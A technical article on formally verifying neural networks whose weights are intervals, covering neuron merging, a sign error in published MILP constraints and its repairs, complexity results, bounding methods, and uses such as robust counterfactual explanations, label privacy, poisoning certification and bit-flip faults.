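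The two formulas agree if no input is negative. If the inputs add up to −1, the first formula gives a width of zero, as if the weights were fixed. If the sum is below −1, the lower limit is above the upper one, so the constraints have no solution unless the neuron can be inactive.

This probably did not affect Jiang and colleagues' experiments. They tested four datasets about income, criminal recidivism and credit, and all the inputs were non-negative because they rescaled continuous features to run from 0 to 1 and represented discrete ones by zeros and ones. But people also often prepare data by subtracting the average from each feature, which makes many values negative, and someone who combined this with the published constraints could get false guarantees. Jiang and colleagues have released their code, which may handle negative inputs correctly even if the printed constraints do not.

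### Two repairs

One repair is to split each input into a positive and a negative part. We write x = p − n, where p and n are both non-negative, and use a variable r that must be 0 or 1 to ensure that at least one of them is zero:

p ≤ B · r, n ≤ B · (1 − r)

Here B is any upper bound on the absolute value of x. An edge with weights from l to u now contributes at least l · p − u · n and at most u · p − l · n. If x is positive, n is 0 and the limits are the same as before. If x is negative, p is 0 and l and u swap places. For example, if x = −2 and the weights range from −3 to −2, then n is 2 and the limits are 4 and 6.

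In the three-output example, the sum that h receives now lies between −p − n and p + n. Since p + n equals |x|, h can take any value from 0 to |x|. On inputs from −1 to 1, h is therefore at most 1, the same maximum as in the merged network. On inputs from −1 to −0.5, where the published constraints had no solution, the solver now correctly finds that h can reach 1 and y1 can reach 2.

The split needs one 0/1 variable for each input that can have either sign. If an input is negative throughout the region, we know p = 0 and need no extra variable. Leaving out r when the sign is unknown would still be sound, but p and n could then both be 1 at x = 0, and h could reach 2.

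The other repair is to shift the inputs before merging, much as Sotoudeh and Thakur shift negative activation functions. If x ranges from −1 to 1, we can use t = x + 1, which ranges from 0 to 2. To keep the original network's behavior the same, we adjust the biases of its hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(t − 1), h2 = ReLU(−t + 1)

Merging now produces a neuron whose weight and bias each range over [−1, 1]. All source values are non-negative, so the published constraints are correct for this network and need no extra variables. But the merged neuron can combine the weight 1 with the bias 1, which gives h = 3 at t = 2, while the split allowed at most 1.

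The loss occurs because the original neurons pair the weight 1 with the bias −1 and the weight −1 with the bias 1, and independent intervals do not preserve this pairing. An octagon could preserve it by requiring the weight and the bias to add up to 0, but the constraints above cannot handle this condition. A larger shift increases the loss. If we add 10 to x when 1 would have been enough, the bias ranges over [−10, 10] and h can reach 21.

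The split is therefore the better choice unless the extra variables make the program too slow. We can also avoid the problem by leaving the first hidden layer unmerged. Its incoming weights are then single numbers, so the sign of the input doesn't matter, but the abstract network keeps all of that layer's neurons.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal presented the method at NeurIPS in 2019 with a single case study, the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. They report detailed results for one network and mention that several others behaved similarly.

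They merged the neurons at random into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons. These numbers must be per layer, since six hidden layers cannot share two neurons. The abstract networks would then have 12 to 192 hidden neurons, each with one 0/1 variable, compared with 300 hidden neurons in the original. For each size, they tried 30 random groupings and recorded the average, minimum and maximum running times and output bounds.

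The times for building the abstract network and writing down the constraints both rose gradually with the network's size. Gurobi's solving time made up most of the total and rose drastically beyond a certain size. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also describe the solving time as directly proportional to the number of abstract neurons, which does not fit this steep rise. We would expect a steep rise for an NP-hard problem.

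When they encoded the original network without merging any neurons, Gurobi did not return a result. They take this as evidence that abstraction is useful. It shows that merging made this encoding solvable, but not that other methods would have failed on the original network. Katz and colleagues had already verified properties of ACAS Xu networks with their Reluplex tool in 2017. The encoding may also have contributed to the difficulty. If M comes from multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, it can become very large over six layers. For instance, if each layer could triple the size of its input, M would be at least 3^6 = 729 times the size of the network's input.

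Adding abstract neurons made the results more precise by lowering the upper bound on the output, with the sharpest drop among the smallest networks. The bound also depended on how the neurons were grouped. With only two abstract neurons per layer, it varied by a factor of 2 among the random groupings, so choosing the groups well could improve precision without adding neurons. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal leave how to choose them to future work.

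The lower bound was 0 in every run. We learn little from this, because the paper's definition applies ReLU to the output neurons, so no output can be negative. If the original network's scores can fall below zero, we can't tell from this encoding how far they fall.

The paper omits several details a reader would need to judge the method. It shows running times only in graphs, without exact figures, and doesn't state how long Gurobi ran before it was stopped. It also doesn't identify the network or compare the tool with another verifier. Because Gurobi never finished on the original network, there is no exact output range against which to measure the bounds. The bounds improved with size, but we don't know how close even the best of them came to the exact range.

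Some of these points appear in the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. One reviewer called the network "rather toy" and said the method's usefulness could not be evaluated without a comparison. Another asked for a timing comparison of different ways to group the neurons and for a measure of how much the method over-approximates. A third, who strongly favored acceptance, asked how many more false alarms the larger output set would cause and what would limit the method on networks of realistic size.

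The paper does not specify the experiment's input region either. If the region contained negative inputs and the toolbox used the constraints as printed, some of the reported upper bounds could be too low.

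## How hard is the interval problem, and what do faster methods give up?

Verifying an interval network is NP-complete, as is verifying an ordinary one. The interval problem is at least as hard in the worst case, because ordinary networks, as Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define them, are interval networks whose intervals all have zero width.

The problem isn't harder either, because whenever an interval network can reach an unsafe output, there is short evidence of this that a computer can check in polynomial time. The evidence consists of the values of the 0/1 variables in the mixed integer program, which specify which neurons have q = 1 and which inputs are negative. With these values fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so we can use a linear program to check whether they have a solution.

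The argument depends on the sign repair, because the printed constraints miss some violations at negative inputs.

### One input is enough

We can find out what an ordinary network does at a single input by running it, but with interval weights, checking a single input can be as hard as checking a whole region.

An ordinary network whose inputs range over a box, with xi between ai and bi, can be converted into an interval network with the constant input 1. The conversion adds a layer in front of the network, with one neuron per original input. The edge to neuron i gets the weight interval [0, bi − ai], and the biases of the following layer add ai back. Each new neuron has its own weight, so together they can take every combination of values in the shifted box. ReLU leaves these values unchanged because they are non-negative. All other weight intervals have zero width. At the input 1, the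 interval network can produce every output that the ordinary network produces on the box.

The partition problem makes a concrete example. It asks whether we can divide a list of whole numbers c1, …, ck into two groups with equal sums, and it is NP-complete. Let the constant 1 feed k neurons t1, …, tk through weights that range over [0, 2]. The next layer and the outputs have ordinary weights:

pi = ReLU(ti − 1), ni = ReLU(1 − ti)

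y1 = (p1 + n1) + … + (pk + nk)

y2 = c1(p1 − n1) + … + ck(pk − nk)

Since pi + ni is the distance between ti and 1, y1 can reach k only if every ti is 0 or 2. Then y2 adds the numbers in one group and subtracts those in the other. The network can therefore reach y1 = k and y2 = 0 exactly when a fair division exists. For example, t = (2, 2, 0) produces these outputs for the numbers 3, 5 and 8, but no choice of t produces them for 3, 5 and 9.

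Checking only the endpoints of each weight interval is unsound. In the example, y1 equals k for every combination of endpoints, but it is 0 when all the weights are 1.

This network has two hidden layers. The problem is easy with one hidden layer and a fixed input, because each hidden neuron ranges independently over an interval we can calculate directly, and we can then handle the outputs with a linear program.

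Inputs that can be positive or negative cause a separate difficulty, even in a network without any ReLU. Suppose an output neuron has k inputs and k weights, all between −1 and 1, and the inputs must satisfy c1x1 + … + ckxk = 0. For a given input, the largest possible output is |x1| + … + |xk|. Some allowed input makes this equal k exactly when the numbers c1, …, ck can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether such a split exists is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. If the weights were fixed, a single linear program would find the largest output. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time encoding can replace the 0/1 variables that the sign repair adds with linear constraints alone in every case.

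### When wide intervals make the problem easier

A neuron needs the 0/1 variable q only if its upper sum U can be both positive and negative on the input region, so more uncertainty about the weights doesn't always mean more work. The neuron's value z ranges from ReLU(L) to ReLU(U). If U is never negative, the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ L and z ≤ U describe this range without q, even if L changes sign.

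If no input is negative and the upper end of every weight and bias interval is at least 0, then no U is negative and the verification problem is a linear program. Merging neurons makes this case more likely, because the upper end of a merged interval comes from the largest weight in the group. When Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal merged 50 neurons per layer into two, a typical interval between hidden layers covered hundreds of weights, so at least one of them was very likely positive.

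Smaller groups leave more intervals that are entirely negative, so more neurons need a real choice between two cases. This may explain part of the steep rise in Gurobi's solving time as the abstract networks grew. The smallest networks, though, also gave the loosest output bounds.

### Interval arithmetic

Faster methods avoid the search and accept bounds that may be too wide. The simplest is interval arithmetic, which computes bounds layer by layer. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) gave the formulas for ordinary networks, where the sign of each weight determines which end of the source neuron's interval to use.

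Interval weights need only a small change. If a source neuron lies between a and b, with a ≥ 0, and the weight lies between l and u, then

smallest contribution = l · a if l ≥ 0, otherwise l · b

largest contribution = u · b if u ≥ 0, otherwise u · a

We add up the lower and upper contributions separately, add the corresponding end of the bias interval to each sum, and apply ReLU to both results. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network a few times.

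For the two-input network from the previous section, with inputs from 0 to 1, this gives an upper bound of 5, the same as the quick estimate there. The exact maximum is 4.

The extra 1 comes from x1, which feeds both hidden neurons. A large x1 raises h1 and lowers h2, but when we replace both neurons by intervals, we lose the information that they share an input. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) calls this the dependency problem and illustrates it by subtracting an interval from itself. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

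The loss can build up with depth, as in this network that only copies its inputs. Let a and b lie between 0 and 1. One layer computes

s = ReLU(a + b), d = ReLU(a − b + 1)

and the next recovers the inputs:

a = ReLU((s + d − 1) / 2), b = ReLU((s − d + 1) / 2)

The sums are never negative, so ReLU changes nothing, and we can repeat the two layers any number of times without changing a or b. But interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] for both s and d, and then [0, 1.5] for the recovered a. After ten layers, its upper bound on a is about 6.3, while the true maximum is still 1.

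Xiang and colleagues prove a limit on this error for ordinary networks. With ReLU, the excess width is at most the width of the input region times the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. The product can be huge in a deep network, but it is fixed, so cutting the input region into small enough pieces makes the error as small as we like.

This guarantee fails for interval weights. Suppose the input is x = 1 and a neuron h has an incoming weight between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ, where δ is at most 0.5. Let y1 = 2h and y2 = w · h, with w between 0 and 2. Then y1 − y2 is never negative, but interval arithmetic gives −4δ as its lower bound. The error is proportional to the width of the interval for h's incoming weight. We can't reduce it by shrinking the input region, which is already a single point.

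### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. It stores two linear functions of the inputs, one below the neuron's value and one above it, instead of two numbers. Kern and colleagues give an example with two neurons whose upper bounds are ½x1 + ½x2 + 1 and ½x1 − ½x2 + 1, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Adding these bounds and subtracting ½ gives x1 + 3/2, because x2 cancels. The result is therefore at most 2.5, while interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3.5.

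ReLU is the difficult step, since it isn't linear. If its argument s ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the usual remedy is to replace its graph by the triangle

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u(s − l) / (u − l).

The last constraint is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). This triangle relaxation allows every correct value of z and some incorrect ones.

For an interval network, we can first remove the weights as in the exact encoding and then relax what is left. The upper line only has to cover ReLU(U), so we use the range of U alone. In the two-input network, the upper sum for h1 is x1 + 2x2, which is never negative and needs no relaxation. The upper sum for h2 is 2x2 − 2x1, which ranges from −2 to 2. The upper line for h2 is therefore

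h2 ≤ 2(2x2 − 2x1 + 2) / 4 = 1 − x1 + x2.

Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + 3x2 ≤ 4, and 4 is the exact maximum.

The bound depends on the range we choose for each line. With the full range of possible sums, [−1, 3] for h1 and [−3, 2] for h2, it would have been 4.25. Kern and colleagues credit the idea of relaxing the lower and upper bounds separately to Wang and colleagues, who used it earlier for ordinary networks. This approach suits interval networks particularly well because their weight intervals widen the gap between L and U.

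At the input (1, 1), the relaxed bound is 4, although y can't exceed 3 there. The overall answer is exact only because the true maximum lies at another input with x2 = 1. If we restrict x1 to between 0.5 and 1, the exact maximum becomes 3.5, but the relaxation gives about 3.67.

The same calculation helps the exact method. With M = 5 for every neuron, the solver's first upper bound for this network was 7. We can instead set M in the third constraint to the amount by which U can fall below zero, and M in the fourth to the largest value of U. Allowing q to be any number between 0 and 1 then gives exactly the triangle, so the solver would start from an upper bound of 4. Calculating these constants takes little compute and could save a good deal of branching in deep networks.

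### Treating weights as if they were inputs

Several papers developed similar bounds for classifiers whose weights might change slightly, without any merging of neurons. *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) fixes the input and lets every weight in one layer change by at most ε. All values before that layer are known numbers, so the sums in the layer are linear functions of its weights. The weights can then be treated the way inputs usually are, and the existing methods for bounding the later layers apply almost unchanged. This gives a formula for each output's bounds, and a bisection search finds the largest ε for which those bounds guarantee that the predicted class stays the same.

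This works less well when two layers change, because the weights of one layer then multiply those of the other. Weng and colleagues use their linear bounds up to the second changed layer and interval arithmetic from there on. Merging neurons throughout a network makes the weights uncertain in nearly every layer, so their method would then consist mostly of interval arithmetic. The signs in the two-layer formulas also need checking before the method is implemented, because the printed lower bound adds ε times the size of the source values when it should subtract it. As printed, the lower and upper bounds are equal if the source values are known exactly.

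In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu, Shi and colleagues allow all the weights to change at once. Their software, auto_LiRPA, represents a network as a graph of operations in which weights and inputs are both starting nodes. It works backward from the output, replacing each operation with linear bounds in terms of the nodes that feed it, until only inputs and weights remain. To save time, it can bound the intermediate neurons with interval arithmetic and use the slower backward pass only for the output.

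Multiplying a weight by a neuron's value is now an operation that needs a linear bound of its own. For a weight w between l and u and a value v that is at least a, the product (u − w)(v − a) can't be negative, and expanding it gives

w · v ≤ u · v + a · w − u · a.

If w can reach u independently of everything else, the maximum of the right-hand side is u · v, which we can write down directly. Keeping w as a variable therefore gains nothing here when every weight has its own interval and the sources are non-negative. It is useful when a constraint ties weights together. Xu and colleagues tested such a case on a small image classifier, where they limited the sum of the squares of all the weight changes.

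Other work bounds the margin by which a classifier's score for one class exceeds its score for another. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) derives such a bound by tracking the error from a changed layer through the rest of the network. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) describes this bound as far less precise than its own, because it assumes the worst case for the change in each layer. The newer paper gives a formula for the smallest weight change that breaks robustness, using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the weights do. One constant can't reflect that some merged weights have wide intervals and others narrow ones, so I expect bounds of this kind to work better for small uniform changes than for abstraction.

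### Meyer's two methods

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) studies the full interval problem, with intervals for the inputs, all weights and all biases. Meyer describes the problem as unexplored for feed-forward networks, apparently unaware of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's solution. The paper therefore compares its two new methods with each other, but not with the exact range.

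The simpler of the two extends error-based symbolic interval propagation (ESIP), which stores one linear function for each neuron and a separate record of the errors that ReLU introduces. When the weights are uncertain, the function is no longer linear, because after k layers it contains products of an input and k weights. Meyer stores the coefficients in a matrix whose size grows exponentially with depth. For three layers of 20 neurons, the matrix would take up 215 gigabytes.

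Much of this is due to the storage format. The matrix has a column for every combination of a weight with an earlier term, although most combinations never occur in the network. A list of only the terms that occur would have fewer than 200,000 entries for the same network. But the number of terms would still grow about twentyfold with each layer, so a better format would only postpone the problem.

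Meyer's main method uses mixed monotonicity. If a function increases in every variable, its maximum over a box is at the corner where all the variables are largest. For a variable in which the function mostly increases but sometimes decreases, the method still uses the variable's largest value, then adds a correction equal to the steepest possible decrease times the width of the variable's interval. For a variable in which the function mostly decreases, it uses the smallest value and corrects for the steepest possible increase. The method only needs bounds on the derivatives, so it also covers activation functions such as SiLU, which falls slightly before it rises.

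We can apply mixed monotonicity to the whole network at once or to one layer at a time. According to Meyer (2021), *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, the derivative bounds for a whole network may be very wide, while going layer by layer loses the dependence on the inputs. Since we can't tell in advance which loss is worse, the algorithm analyzes every run of consecutive layers as a separate network and intersects the resulting intervals.

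The 2023 experiments used ten random sets of intervals for each network size, with all the bounds between −1 and 1. These are the averages for ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer:

| Layers | Output width, mixed monotonicity | Time | Output width, ESIP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 21.2 | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 0.25 s | 263 | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | 0.64 s | out of memory | – |
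| 6 | 2,866,970 | 4.2 s | – | – |
| 10 | 44,421,135,944 | 18 s | – | – |

Mixed monotonicity also handled SiLU networks with ten layers of 100 neurons in about 47 minutes, using less than a gigabyte of memory. Its running time grew roughly with the cube of both the depth and the number of neurons per layer.

The method is fast enough, but the widths grow about tenfold with each layer. Part of that growth is real. If the ends of each interval are two independent random numbers between −1 and 1, the upper end is ⅓ on average, so an instantiation that uses all the upper ends multiplies the values by about 20/3, or nearly 7, in each layer. The rest may be over-approximation, but we can't tell how much without exact ranges. Random intervals this wide are also a harsh test, and the widths might grow more slowly in a carefully merged network.

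Mixed monotonicity looks weaker on small examples than in the comparison with ESIP. For a weight between −1 and 2 and a value between 0 and 1, the product lies between −1 and 2. Interval arithmetic finds this range exactly, but the printed mixed-monotonicity formula gives [−1, 3]. For the two-input network, the printed algorithm gives an upper bound of 6, compared with 5 from interval arithmetic and 4 from the triangle relaxation.

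This is easy to fix because the algorithm already uses interval arithmetic to bound the derivatives. Intersecting its results with those intervals would reduce the 6 to 5. Meyer's code may already do something like this, since it and ESIP have the same average width for one layer, even though ESIP is exact there and the printed formula usually isn't.

### Branch and bound

Gurobi solves the mixed integer program by splitting on q, and the same kind of search works with any of these bounds. We discard the parts that the bounds prove safe and split the others again. Meanwhile, we pick inputs and weights from the remaining parts and run the resulting instantiations to look for one that violates the property. Kern and colleagues describe splits on inputs and on ReLU neurons for ordinary networks, and interval networks also allow splits on weights.

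Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 3.6 in the two-input network when x1 lies between 0.5 and 1. The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3.67, which is slightly too high to prove this. If we split on h2, the case h2 = 0 gives y ≤ 3, and in the other case h2 is at most U, which gives y ≤ 3.5, so the property holds. Splitting the inputs at x1 = 0.75 also works, with bounds of 3.55 and 3.4.

But splitting a weight interval in half doesn't tighten the bound here, because one half keeps the interval's upper end and so has the same U and the same bound of 3.67.

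Splitting on ReLU neurons gives a complete method if we compute the bounds with linear programs. Once we fix the case for every neuron and the sign of every input, the linear program is exact, and there are only finitely many cases. With interval arithmetic, the method is incomplete. In the copying network above, every neuron is always active, so there is nothing to split, but the bounds are still inexact.

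Input splitting works well for ordinary networks with few inputs. Xiang and colleagues split an input box only if its output interval touches the unsafe region. For a random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons, they needed 4,095 boxes and 21 seconds, while an earlier method that divided the input region evenly needed 111,556 boxes and 294 seconds. Their algorithm stops and returns "Uncertain" if a box becomes smaller than a chosen tolerance and its output interval still touches the unsafe region.

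For an interval network, input splitting alone may never finish, however small the tolerance. The partition network has only one input value, so there is no region to divide. The triangle relaxation doesn't help either, because it allows ti = 1 with pi and ni both equal to ½. These values give y1 = k and y2 = 0 for every list of numbers, including 3, 5 and 9. To rule them out, we have to split on the ReLU neurons or the weights.

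Splitting the weights does help in that network, because cutting [0, 2] at 1 settles which of pi and ni is zero. If we keep splitting both weights and inputs, even the interval arithmetic bounds become as tight as we like, so we can prove any property that holds with some margin. But there are many weights to split. An abstract network with six hidden layers of eight neurons has 320 weights between its hidden layers alone, compared with 48 hidden neurons. Since linear programs remove the weights exactly, it is better to split ReLU neurons in an interval network, starting with those whose upper sum U changes sign.

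## Who else has had to verify networks with interval weights?

Interval networks also appear outside merging. A bank may retrain a classifier, a memory fault may change one of its weights, or someone may remove a person's record from the training data. In each case we no longer know the weights exactly and want a property to hold for every network that could result. We want the same guarantee for a merged network, but its intervals are usually wider or affect more weights, so some methods don't carry over.

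### Explanations that should survive retraining

When a classifier rejects a mortgage application, a counterfactual explanation tells the applicant which changes would have led to approval, such as a better credit rating. If the bank retrains the classifier while the applicant is making these changes, the new version may still reject the application. Jiang and colleagues therefore let every weight and bias move by at most δ and check whether all the resulting classifiers would accept the changed application.

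One of their examples has no hidden layer. The classifier computes −x1 + x2 and accepts if the result is at least 0. It rejects (0.7, 0.5), and raising x2 to 0.7 would be just enough for approval. But if each weight can change by up to 0.1, the score at (0.7, 0.7) can fall to −1.1 · 0.7 + 0.9 · 0.7 = −0.14. At (0.7, 0.86), the lowest possible score is 0.004, so this explanation stays valid under every allowed change, but the applicant has to raise x2 by 0.36 instead of 0.2.

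For neural networks, Jiang and colleagues find the lowest score with Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's mixed integer program. Jiang's networks have two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons, and the input is a single point. Because the input is fixed, we can calculate the ranges in the first hidden layer directly, and only the second layer needs 0/1 variables. There are at most 20 of these, far fewer than for an ACAS Xu network with an input region.

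To find realistic values of δ, they fine-tuned the classifiers on new data and measured how far the weights moved. The largest change was between 0 and about 0.3, depending on the dataset and the amount of new data. Retraining from scratch can move the weights almost anywhere, so there they chose the smallest δ that made all the explanations in a validation set stay valid after several actual retrainings.

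They then generated explanations for 20 inputs from each of four datasets, repeated this five times, and tested the results on 15 retrained classifiers. With a standard method that looks for the closest counterfactual, 22% to 63% of explanations stayed valid, depending on the dataset. Adding the interval check, with δ taken from fine-tuning on a tenth of the new data, raised this to 100% on all four. But the explanations were two to six times as far from the original input as those found without the check, and generating 20 of them took 3 to 37 seconds instead of about a second or less. A second method, which searches the training data for robust examples, took up to 11 minutes because it may have to solve the program for many data points.

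*Provably Robust and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks via Robust Optimisation* (2023) uses the same check in an optimisation problem that also requires the explanation to lie in a plausible region of the input space.

With more than two classes, Jiang and colleagues compute a separate output range for each class and require the lowest score of the desired class to be at least the highest score of every other. This is sound, but it can reject explanations that are robust. One of their examples computes

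h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2)

y1 = h1 − h2, y2 = 0.5 · h2, y3 = h2 − h1

and lets each weight move by 0.05, including those that are 0. At the input (1.8, 2), y2 can be as low as 0.715 and y3 as high as 0.77, so the test is inconclusive. But y3 is large when h1 is small and h2 is large, while y2 is smallest when h1 is large and h2 is small. If we maximise y3 − y2 instead, we get −0.135, so the second class always beats the third. It also beats the first, which never exceeds 0.37. This better test would need no new encoding.

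### Changes that are allowed but unlikely or irrelevant

Requiring an explanation to remain valid under every weight change within δ can be stricter than necessary. On Jiang and colleagues' validation sets, the values of δ that were sufficient were only about as large as the changes from fine-tuning on 2% of the new data, yet the explanations remained valid after complete retraining. An explanation that fails for some choice of weights within δ may still work for all the networks that training is likely to produce.

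Some of the allowed networks also don't matter for the question. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) gives the example of a linear classifier with weights 1 and −1 and bias −2. The classifier gives the input (4, 1) a score of 1 and the counterfactual (−4, −1) a score of −5, so they fall into different classes. The intervals also allow weights −1 and −3 with bias 0, which change the scores to −7 and 7 and so swap the two classes. Interval arithmetic and CROWN-IBP, which combines it with linear bounds, therefore can't prove that the counterfactual keeps its class.

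However, this network also reverses the decision on the original input, so the person would no longer need the explanation. We can exclude such cases by requiring

4w1 + w2 + b ≥ 0.

The counterfactual's score, −4w1 − w2 + b, is then at most 2b. If b cannot be positive, the counterfactual cannot change to the other class. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* keeps this restriction in its analysis and proves that the explanation is robust.

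The restriction is a linear inequality on several weights, so this classifier is a single-layer polyhedral network if we count the bias as a weight. With hidden layers, the same requirement would involve products of weights from different layers, which a polyhedral network could not express exactly.

### Testing a sample of the networks

*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is NP-complete to check exactly whether one explanation is robust. We already know that verifying an interval network can be hard even for a single input, but the earlier constructions kept many weights fixed. Here every weight can vary by up to the same δ. The proof turns a logical formula into a network in which certain weights stand for true or false, and extra neurons detect weights that don't clearly represent either value.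 Since all the other weights can vary too, the proof also has to limit how much they change the result.

They conclude that exact methods will not scale and propose a sampling method instead. It draws n networks at random from the allowed set and runs the explanation through each one. If fewer than a fraction R of the allowed networks accepted the explanation, the chance that all n samples accept it would be less than Rⁿ. With R = 0.995 and n = 1,378, Rⁿ is about 0.001, so if all the samples accept, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of the allowed networks reject the explanation. The paper gives this last share as 0.05, but it should be 0.005.

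To find the largest suitable δ, their algorithm doubles δ until the explanation fails on a sample, then narrows the value by bisection. Reaching a δ near 0.1 takes about 20 tests, each with new samples. A single test has a 0.1% chance of error, so the chance of a wrong result across all the tests could be as high as 2%.

Marzari and colleagues checked the method on a small random network. Sampling 100,000 networks gave δ = 0.115 for a guarantee that at least 90% were robust. They then split the weight intervals repeatedly and computed output ranges for the pieces. After seven rounds, they had proved about 92% of the pieces robust and left 8% undecided, which agrees with the guarantee. However, the test input was −2.57, and the printed constraints from Jiang and colleagues are wrong for negative inputs, so the check is reliable only if the code computed the ranges another way.

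In tests on four datasets, retraining moved some weights much further than the δ for which the MILP had certified the explanations. On one credit dataset, the largest change was 1.28 when δ was 0.05. Even so, all the MILP explanations remained valid. Explanations found by sampling were 10% to 64% closer to the original input. All of them remained valid on three datasets, but only 94% did on the credit dataset.

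A guarantee that allows a small risk of error may be reasonable for explanations, but for a merged network it implies almost nothing about the original. Merging only ensures that some instantiation matches the original at each input, and that instantiation may be extremely rare. In the three-output example at x = 1, the only matching instantiation has 0.5 for the first weight and 2, 2 and 0 for the others, and a random sample has probability zero of containing it.

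Random weights also tend to cancel out. Suppose a neuron has 100 sources with value 1 and all its weights range over [−1, 1]. The sum can reach 100, but its standard deviation under uniform sampling is only about 5.8. The largest sum among 1,378 samples would typically be around 19. Sampling is still a quick way to look for violations in a merged network before trying to prove there are none, but searching for extreme weights would be better than drawing them uniformly.

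### Networks whose weights have probabilities

Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over their weights. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) studies the probability that randomly drawn weights give a network that is safe for every input in a region. It looks for weight sets in which every network is safe and uses interval arithmetic or linear bounds to prove this. The probability of such a set is a lower bound on the probability of safety. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also uses sets of unsafe weights to get an upper bound.

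If the safe set is a box, it is an interval network, and its proof covers all of its instantiations. The bounding step therefore transfers to merged networks, although the final probability does not. To verify a merged network, we would have to prove its entire weight set safe, either as one box or as several boxes that together cover it. Even a tiny part left out could contain the instantiation that matches the original network.

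Covering most of the probability can also require fairly wide boxes. Suppose a network has 1,000 independent, normally distributed weights. A box that extends three standard deviations on either side of each mean has a 99.7% chance of containing any given weight, but only about a 7% chance of containing all 1,000. Extending the box to four standard deviations raises the chance of containing them all to about 94%. A Bayesian verifier can instead add up the probabilities of many smaller boxes, but the number of possible boxes grows quickly with the number of weights.

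### One network standing for thousands

In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) try to prevent a classifier's labels from revealing who was in its training data. They compare the classifier with every network, usually several thousand in total, that the same training procedure would produce with one data point left out. If all of these networks give an input the same label as the original, the label reveals nothing about whether any particular data point was included.

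The LUCID system calculates a confidence threshold for each label, where confidence is how far the highest score exceeds the next. In one example the threshold is 0.05, so LUCID returns the label unchanged when the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. When they are 0.52 and 0.48, the difference is only 0.04, and LUCID chooses the label with a random mechanism that protects privacy.

To find the threshold, LUCID must compute the highest confidence at which any of the thousands of networks disagrees with the original. It replaces each group of similar networks with a single abstraction that covers them all, which it calls a hyper-network. We can build one by giving each weight an interval that contains its values across the group. LUCID uses a MILP to compare the original with the hyper-network, and if the result may be too loose, it splits the group into clusters of more similar networks.

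The hull of the weights is enough to cover a group of networks. It doesn't have to be multiplied by the size of the group, as it does for merged neurons, because a user receives the answer of only one network.

LUCID speeds up the search by bounding the difference between each neuron in the original network and the corresponding neuron in the hyper-network. If the difference is small, it uses a linear relaxation for that neuron, which loses some precision but removes a difficult choice from the MILP. Merged neurons don't correspond one-to-one with the original neurons, so this step would need a different comparison, perhaps between a merged neuron and the average of its group. Clustering is easier to transfer. Grouping neurons with similar weights would keep the merged intervals narrow, and a verifier could split the groups that cause the most imprecision.

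The evaluation covers fully connected and convolutional classifiers on four datasets about malicious cryptocurrency mining, Twitter spam, income and credit card defaults. LUCID reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average while ensuring that removing any one data point would not change any answer. With weaker privacy requirements, the reduction was 1.2%. Two methods that add noise during training reduced accuracy by 12.7% on average, but they protect every possible training set, while LUCID protects only the given one.

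LUCID loses little accuracy, which suggests that the verifier's bounds are fairly tight on these networks, even though the threshold has to hold for all inputs and not just for one explanation. If the threshold were far too high, LUCID would randomise many labels unnecessarily and lose more accuracy.

### Uncertain training data

An attacker who changes some of the training data also makes the trained weights uncertain. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) addresses this problem, and *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers it along with privacy and the removal of training data. *FullCert* (2024) covers both training and the use of the trained network. If we can find an interval for each weight that contains all its possible values after training, we have an interval network to verify.

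Finding these intervals can be harder than verifying the network, because training consists of many updates and each one depends on the current weights. Suppose each update replaces w with w − 0.1w. The true range of w shrinks by a tenth each time, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of w as independent and widens the range by a tenth instead. After 100 updates, the computed interval is almost 14,000 times its original width. A method has to track these dependencies or restart from tighter bounds, or the final intervals could be too wide to verify the network.

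### Flipped bits in quantized networks

Hardware faults can change a weight after training. In a Rowhammer attack, an attacker repeatedly accesses rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, check whether such an attack could make a classifier give a wrong answer anywhere in an input region. They study quantized networks, which store weights as small integers, typically of 4 or 8 bits.

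One flipped bit can change a weight considerably. A weight stored as the 8-bit integer 85 becomes −43 if the sign bit flips. Flipping any one of the other bits gives a value between 21 and 117. The smallest interval containing all these values is [−43, 117], which covers more than half of the range from −128 to 127.

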